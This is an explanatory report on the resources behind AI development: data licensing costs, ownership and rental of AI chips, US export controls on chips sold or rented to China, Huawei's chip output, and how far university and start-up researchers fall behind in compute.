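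Although these collections are free to download, their pages still belong to the people who wrote them, and anyone who trains on them depends on fair use or a similar copyright exception. Researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI avoided this problem in 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or has an open licence. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, but worse than newer models trained on far more text.

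At 20 tokens per parameter, 1 trillion tokens are enough for a training run that uses about as much computing power as GPT-3's. So openly licensed text can support a lot of research and many specialised products, but a leading model needs about 40 times as much text.

### Do restrictions favour rich developers?

Critics say paywalls and settlements harm small developers most, and the amounts support this. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about a fifth of what it spent on compute in 2025, or two weeks of compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The settlement is 28 times the revenue of the Chinese developer MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025. Ross closed in 2021, five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

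Charging by the page would also weigh more heavily on small runs, since compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. Suppose that every site charged one cent for a page of 1,750 tokens and that developers kept everything they bought:

| Tokens | Price of the text | Price of the compute | Text ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $5.7 million | $0.6 million | 10 |
| 10 trillion | $57 million | $58 million | 1 |
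| 41 trillion | $230 million | $960 million | 0.2 |

If websites generally charged for crawling, a university training a model on the scale of GPT-3 would pay ten times as much for text as for chips, and Grok 4 would have cost xAI about a quarter more. Most sites don't charge, and the largest developers currently spend far less on data than on compute. OpenAI's deal with News Corp comes to about $50 million a year, a thousandth of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Spending $1 billion on practice tasks would equal about 5% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of 2026.

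Supporters of the restrictions argue that they protect people whose work is valuable to developers. The settlement gives this some support, since about $2,900 remains for each book after the $101 million that the judge awarded to the lawyers. Small developers that obtain their books lawfully owe nothing under the settlement. The free collections already hold more text than most universities or start-ups can afford to process.

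That answers the critics about general web text. It does not help a start-up that needs current news, medical records or a rival's legal database, because the owner can set a price or refuse access. Copyright exceptions for research would reduce the harm to universities without depriving owners of licence income from commercial developers. The EU already has one, but American researchers have to rely on the same unsettled doctrine of fair use as OpenAI.

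## Which companies and countries hold the AI chips?

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies officially own about 5%. But ownership is a poor guide to who trains models, because owners rent out many of their chips. OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it. Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips abroad that US rules stop them from buying.

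### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the AI compute it tracks in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google is the largest owner, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

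| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of about 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| All five hyperscalers | 14 million | 71% |
| Google alone | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta alone | 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases | 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate who holds them. It divides Nvidia's revenue by average prices to estimate the number of chips sold. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI checks these estimates against each company's capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft and about 13% to Meta.

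A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get a discount. If hyperscalers account for a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, a dollar of their money buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips than their spending suggests.

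About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips went to owners that Epoch AI can't identify individually with this method, mostly smaller cloud companies.

Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's, which made sense until 2025. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, now also supplies TPU systems for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter. That is half the computing power of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025, so the ownership table could soon look quite different.

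### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
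| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own Colossus sites |

SpaceXAI is xAI under its new name, after a merger with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed its electrical capacity. For DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips. Google has said about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves companies using its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Meta presents a similar problem, since outsiders estimated in mid-2025 that it used about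 half of its chips to select posts and advertisements.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. A rival's figures are weak evidence, but the hardware at Anthropic's known sites also suggests that it has more than a million chips in total.

These figures cover research, training and inference together, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. They leave out the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips might add a quarter to each developer's total. No Chinese developer is on the list.

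The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38–51% of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running at the time. Recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video models, and research in fields such as biology used much of the rest.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything

At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost $72 billion to build, more than five times its revenue for the year. Renting spreads the payments over the years when the chips bring in revenue. The cloud companies also already had land, power contracts and chip orders when AI developers needed them, and they have been willing to invest in their customers.

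Developers that get their computing power from other companies depend on a few suppliers, and sometimes on a single site. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or two fifths of the computing power Anthropic was using. Such a developer can't switch suppliers quickly, because others have little spare capacity and its engineers must rewrite software to use a different type of chip. Construction delays, or a supplier that favours its own models, would directly affect the developer's research.

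Suppliers depend on their customers too. OpenAI is the largest customer of Oracle's cloud business, and Epoch AI's figures imply that about half of the Nvidia computing power Oracle bought in the first nine months of 2025 went to OpenAI's site in Abilene. Oracle would struggle to find another tenant of that size if OpenAI stopped paying.

Both developers have responded by adding suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. In April, Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, about twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025. The company renting them out also makes Grok, a direct competitor to Anthropic's Claude.

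SpaceXAI gave up about half of its 2025 capacity in that deal. A company loses money on chips that its own products leave idle, and in 2026 Anthropic was short enough of capacity to pay a high price. SpaceX has since made renting out data centres part of its business, and Google is also a customer. Google itself rents chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all compete with Gemini. These arrangements let developers with revenue but no data centres keep up with developers that own them. They also let Google profit from its rivals' growth, and would give it considerable power over them if capacity became even scarcer.

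OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each would have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Since newer chips do more per watt, that would mean roughly four times as much computing power as a year earlier.

### What China may buy

The US government can restrict sales of AI chips almost everywhere, because American companies design most of them and US export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, began limiting these exports to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since.

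As of December 2026, Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best chips, the Blackwell generation and later, to Chinese companies. They can't avoid this ban by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm is.

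The H200, an H100 with more memory, is a partial exception. Since January 2026, officials have decided applications to export such chips case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments to China and Macau at half the number of the same product shipped to American customers and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

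Few chips have reached China through licensed sales. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, or about 0.3% of the computing power Nvidia was expected to ship in 2026. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before and soon returned, but The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) found no sign that the restrictions would ease.

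China's government has also limited purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, but Beijing has told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

### Closing the rental route

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could legally rent thousands of them from, for example, a Singaporean company with a data centre in Malaysia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Malaysian data centres had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh notes that the US government had mostly chosen to allow this.

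The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

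According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 2.3×10^24 FLOP, about 70% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

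A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models, but not for a leading model. It also cannot easily combine many small rentals, because the rule adds up capacity across data centres that are linked to share work.

The rule also requires licences for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Finally, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing, which it had never enforced, along with the framework's controls on large models' parameters.

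### Smuggling, and how much compute China really has

Smugglers mostly get chips through companies that assemble servers and through small cloud providers in Asia. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Super Micro of shipping at least $500 million, and possibly $2.5 billion, of Nvidia servers to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion of chips, some of which may have gone to China. Megaspeed's data centres allegedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it ordered.

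Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are necessarily rough. Epoch AI puts the total at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, while Chinese companies had officially bought about 400,000 from Nvidia since 2022. Smugglers may therefore have brought in more than Nvidia sold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure is the power of the servers, it corresponds to 1.0 million H100-equivalents if the chips are all H100s, or 1.3 million if they are all Blackwells. Both numbers are in the upper half of Epoch AI's range.

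Rented chips are as hard to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) concludes that 670,000 H100-equivalents is a likely figure if press reports are accurate, and cites an estimate of about 1 million from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Adding the pieces gives a range for everything Chinese companies could use:

| Source | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought officially | 0.4 |
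| Other official purchases, mostly Huawei | about 0.6 |
| Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 0.3–1.6 |
| Rented abroad | 0.7–1.0 |
| Total | 2.0–3.6 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.7 million by adding up supply and 2.8 million from how much computing Chinese services need. The second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, as its author admits, so the close agreement may be luck. ChinaTalk also warns that such totals ignore software, a weak point of Chinese chips.

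If the estimate of 2.7 million is right, all of China's companies together had about one and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that would be enough for a single training run 17 times the size of Grok 4's. But the chips are spread among many companies and sites, and most of the companies also need chips to serve their users.

The table also shows that rental provided a quarter to a third or more of China's computing power, if 2.7 million is the total. If the new rule ended all rental, Chinese developers would lose about as much computing power as Huawei can produce in a year.

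### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as fast, judging by their specifications. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei will add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even using the high end of the estimates for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the figure would be only 6%.

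High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle. Chinese factories make little of it and US rules restrict imports, so Huawei has built its production around whatever memory it can find:

| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign stocks and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled memory | 80,000 |

The stocks of foreign high-bandwidth memory will probably run out by the end of 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China will make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then slow chips will be a larger problem than memory, because China's factories can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does.

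Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calculates that Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, had a third of the speed of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. Nvidia's chips have since become better value. If Huawei's new Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for generating answers than for pretraining.

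Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite photographs to follow the construction of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judge that a building is running when the images show coloured streaks from spinning cooling fans and cars parked outside. They estimate the building's power from its cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, at a cost of $6.4 billion.

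A study summarised on Epoch AI's list of publications puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. Based on a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, Horinger's three buildings come to 5%. A fourth, which Epoch AI expects to open in late December, would raise that to 7%. Horinger also uses nearly twice as much electricity as OpenAI's Abilene site for the same computing power.

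Horinger could still do 2.5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, about twelve times the compute used to train GPT-4 and half that used to train Grok 4. Huawei's less mature software would probably keep actual utilisation below 40%. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays reports of a much bigger one-gigawatt site planned in Ulanqab, which could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

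### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

US export controls have reduced the number of AI chips China can buy. Before the controls began, Chinese customers bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s. The same share of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents, but China's official purchases came to about 1 million. This comparison is crude because Google doesn't sell TPUs to China, but it suggests that the controls cut legal purchases by half or more. Smuggling and rental made up much of the difference.

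DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese chips can be used to train large models, however. Huawei used 8,192 of its Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6, that took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, half as much as GPT-4.

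It is harder to show whether a shortage of chips has held back the models themselves. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's models as not too far behind the leaders, which critics of the controls can take as proof that the controls failed. Supporters can reply that the models would have been better with more chips, which nobody can test. More chips would also have let Chinese companies serve more users, which test scores don't measure.

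In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the export controls. The Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and production and found that Huawei was falling further behind, so he concluded that the US didn't need to sell chips to hold it off. The think tank IFP calculates that unrestricted H200 exports could shrink America's lead, leaving it with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power, depending mainly on how much Chinese companies bought. IFP adds that H200s and Blackwells need much of the same memory and packaging, so when those are short, each chip made for China means fewer for everyone else. That argument is stronger now than when IFP made it, because memory is sold out.

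Huang takes the opposite view, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI chips in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026. Those sales will pay for better chips and give Chinese programmers a reason to write software for them. But the Chinese government wants domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand, so Nvidia would probably have lost much of this market even without the American rules.

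Huawei's lack of memory and advanced factories also weakens Huang's argument for now, because money alone can't buy either. His argument will matter more in the 2030s if China learns to make both.

The newest rule imposes costs on third countries and their suppliers. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since November, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and use foreign data centres for inference. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, and the deadline for existing services is in February, so it is too early to know how much rented capacity China will lose.

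### The rest of the world

Most countries have no AI data centre. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Oxford researchers including Zoe Hawkins and Vili Lehdonvirta, mapped where the large cloud companies rent out AI chips. It divided countries into those with chips suited to training, those with only older chips better suited to inference, and "compute deserts" with none. A later count by the Oxford group, published by *The New York Times* in June 2025, found AI data centres in only 32 countries, about one in six. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations could use for AI.

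The researchers worked from what cloud companies offer customers, so they could see where chips were but not how many, and their data leaves out private sites such as Colossus. Some of the 32 would also have had nothing suitable for a large training run.

Governments that want to depend less on foreign clouds have become important customers for Nvidia, which calls this market "sovereign AI". These sales made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $30 billion, and came mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Together, these buyers spent less than Microsoft. Companies own most of the chips, even where a government promoted the project.

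The Gulf states have the largest ambitions. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the US announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Filled with chips like those in Abilene, it could hold about 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Google owned at the end of 2025. The US has approved far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That is about 90,000 H100-equivalents per company, slightly more than Huawei had running at Horinger in August 2026.

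India has attracted foreign owners of AI chips. In October 2025 Google announced it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI data centre in Visakhapatnam. The Indian government has also arranged for local companies and researchers to rent about 38,000 chips at subsidised prices.

A country that hosts AI chips gets jobs, tax revenue and some legal authority over their use, but the US can still decide who gets the next shipment. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five, and BIS says it may impose import restrictions if a government tolerates evasion. Under the same rule, a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor needs an American licence for its chips, but Microsoft can build one nearby without a licence.

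## What can universities and small companies train?

A research group that has one standard server to itself for a little over three months can train a language model with about 15 billion parameters. Such a server holds eight H100 chips. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they perform

8 × 3.96×10^14 FLOP/s × 8.64×10^6 seconds = 2.7×10^22 FLOP

This is enough compute, by the rule of 6, to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, at the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training GPT-3 took about twelve times as much. Training Grok 4 took about 18,000 times as much, which would take the same server 5,000 years.

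Measured speeds suggest that 100 days is a slightly cautious estimate. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long several kinds of chip would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models, on 300 billion tokens. Eight H100s could train the version with 6.9 billion parameters in 32 days. At the same speed, a model with 15 billion parameters would take about 70 days. But Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from only a few training steps on random data, so their estimates leave out crashes and other delays.

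### What a start-up would pay

The 100-day job takes 19,200 chip-hours. Renting the chips would cost about $53,000 at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 average for completed rentals, or $68,000 at the median advertised rate. The eight-chip server cost about $250,000 to buy in 2024. Spread over a five-year life, that is $14,000 for 100 days of use, before electricity and staff. At $2.74 an hour, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 16 months of constant use, so renting is cheaper for a start-up that needs only one or two runs. The start-up could also finish sooner for the same money by renting 192 chips for 100 hours instead of eight for 100 days, as long as utilisation doesn't fall.

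Larger budgets go further, though not as far as the amounts might suggest. With 20 tokens per parameter, model size grows only with the square root of the money:

| Spent on one run | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Grok 4's compute ÷ this run's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $53,000 | 2.7×10^22 | 15 billion | 0.3 trillion | 18,000 |
| $1 million | 5.2×10^23 | 66 billion | 1.3 trillion | 960 |
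| $10 million | 5.2×10^24 | 208 billion | 4.2 trillion | 96 |

The $1 million model would be nearly the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind presented in 2022. The $10 million run would use more compute than training DeepSeek-V3 did. Free collections of web text are large enough for all three runs.

The table assumes that the first attempt works. Z.ai and MiniMax, the two Chinese developers whose accounts Denain and Wu examined, spent only 12% and 23% of their research compute on final runs. A start-up that split a $1 million computing budget the same way would spend $120,000 to $230,000 on the final run, enough to train a model with 23 to 32 billion parameters.

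### What academic researchers have

Few academics could rent the chips for even the smallest of these runs. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could get four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four A100s running for a week at 40% utilisation perform 3.0×10^20 FLOP, enough to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens.

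Universities mostly buy their chips because renting costs more over the life of a machine. Reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, while buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000. Even so, one survey respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a turn, and 41% of respondents could not run a job across more than one server, which usually limits them to eight GPUs. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster.

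The survey recruited its 50 respondents through social media and word of mouth, which could easily have attracted those most frustrated with their hardware. Its central figure is more reliable than this suggests, because two much larger studies of published papers found almost the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs per paper. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that the median paper of 2025 used hardware with a peak speed of 1,248 teraFLOP/s, equal to that of four A100s.

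Better software settings can partly make up for having few chips. The original training of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, took 64 GPUs for three days. With default settings, four A100 GPUs would need 41 days to repeat it. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days by trying many combinations of known techniques, such as faster code for attention and ways to save memory. One of these discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. This adds arithmetic but frees memory for larger batches, which can save more time than the recalculation takes. Finding the best combination takes only a few hours for each model and type of chip.

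These gains only slightly change which models are within reach. On four A100s, a model with 2.8 billion parameters still takes 71 days to train, and one with 6.9 billion takes 170. Only 17% of the respondents reported pretraining any models with under a billion parameters, while 70–80% used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models.

### University clusters

Some universities own far more than eight chips. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) lists purchases of 384 H100s by Harvard, 600 by the University of Texas at Austin and 300 by Princeton. If Princeton gave all 300 to one project for 100 days, the project could use more than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. In practice, a university divides its cluster among many groups. Meta announced that it would buy 350,000 H100s in the same week that Princeton announced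 its purchase.

The University of Florida's HiPerGator, which has 1,120 A100s, is shared this way. A research group pays $1,200 to use one GPU for five years, much less than the chip costs, because the university pays for electricity, cooling and staff. The group gets priority on as many GPUs as it has paid for. It can borrow up to nine times as many when they are idle, but groups with priority go first. This suits many short experiments better than one long run.

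*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing capacity grew 18% a year at universities from 2020 to 2025, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity would have grown 2.3-fold over five years and industry's 18-fold, so the ratio of industry to university capacity would have risen about eightfold.

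Shu and colleagues barely explain how they calculated their growth rates, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. They report that the fastest laboratory machine went from 0.20 to 1.74 exaFLOP/s in four years (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP), which is growth of 72% a year, not 43%. Their rate for industry is probably too low for AI, because Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in one year. So the gap between universities and companies has probably widened faster than their figures imply.

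Universities are also becoming less equal. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that, across 57 American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. A $250,000 server is a minor purchase for the departments that spend the most but a major one for many others, which may also have nobody to maintain it. National research computing programmes offer such departments another source of chips.

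### Evidence that academics have lost ground

Universities once built most of the field's large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at about 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter by training compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams from industry alone produced 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI found no notable models from academia in 2024.

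The same pattern appears in the choice of research topics. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the summaries of about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". When these words became 10% more common in a branch, the share of papers written by academics alone fell by 1.7%, or by 2.8% in language modelling. The words measure compute only indirectly, and the correlation could partly reflect companies' interest in commercially useful topics, which also tend to need large models.

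Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to establish cause as well as correlation. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used 2012, when AlexNet unexpectedly showed what GPUs could do, as a natural experiment. Deep learning transformed the AI conferences but at first had little effect on others, such as those on software engineering. They combined the other conferences into an artificial comparison group, which let them estimate how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at AI conferences without deep learning:

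| Organisations | Change in papers per AI conference each year |
|---|---|
| Technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

This is good evidence that the rise of deep learning favoured large companies and elite universities. It is weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because deep learning also made skilled researchers scarce and large private datasets valuable. Ahmed and Wahed write that elite universities lacked compute too, yet those universities gained almost as much as the companies. This is partly because companies mainly chose elite universities as partners, so their professors could use a company's chips without the university owning any.

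### Evidence that other shortages matter more

CSET, the think tank that published the 2022 report, surveyed researchers about what held them back, and Lohn and Musser both worked on the survey. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team listed about 31,000 AI researchers in the United States and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses in mid-2022.

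The respondents were more concerned about talent than about compute. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. CSET adds that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

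Compute still constrained many respondents, and 76% said they had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. Respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried.

The survey found no significant difference between academia and industry in the GPU-hours used for the most compute-intensive project. But GPU-hours are a poor measure of computing power, because an hour on a gaming GPU counts the same as an hour on an A100, which is more than four times as fast. The survey also ended before ChatGPT appeared, and fewer than 2% of the people on the list responded. Only 17 respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, too few to show whether the shortage affects small companies more.

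Talent and compute are also harder to separate than the survey questions suggest. Stanford HAI reports that new AI PhDs were equally likely to take jobs in industry and academia in 2011, but nearly 70% went into industry in 2020. It argues that leading researchers go where they can run large experiments. Higher pay also attracts them, and a research scientist at a company such as Meta earned about three times as much as the average computer science professor. A university short of both talent and compute could therefore buy chips and still lose the people who know how to use them.

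### Do papers with more GPUs have more influence?

Hao and colleagues identified 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. About three quarters of the work they examined had a senior author in academia, so a lack of large clusters had not kept academics out of the field. Papers from institutions with more computing speed tended to get more citations, but the number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two groups' compute use overlapped almost completely.

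Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest setup by the chips' peak speed. They then compared the top fifth of papers by this measure with the rest, using papers from 2020 to 2023 so that there had been time for citations to accumulate:

| | Share belonging to the top fifth |
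|---|---|
| GPU capability | 84–90% |
| Citations | 27–32% |
| Paper awards | 20–33% |

If hardware made no difference, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability would have about 20% of the citations. On average, these papers had 21 to 36 times as much GPU capability as the others, but only 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations. Most of the highly cited papers came from outside this group.

Chen and colleagues also compared papers on the same topic from the same year, allowing for differences such as conference and team size. Papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked 3.5 percentage points higher by citations, and adding hardware data to the statistical model improved its predictions very little. But when they modeled the number of citations instead of the rank, the same tenfold increase went with 61% more citations. A few papers receive a large share of all citations, so a moderate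 change in average rank can accompany a big difference in citations among the most-cited papers.

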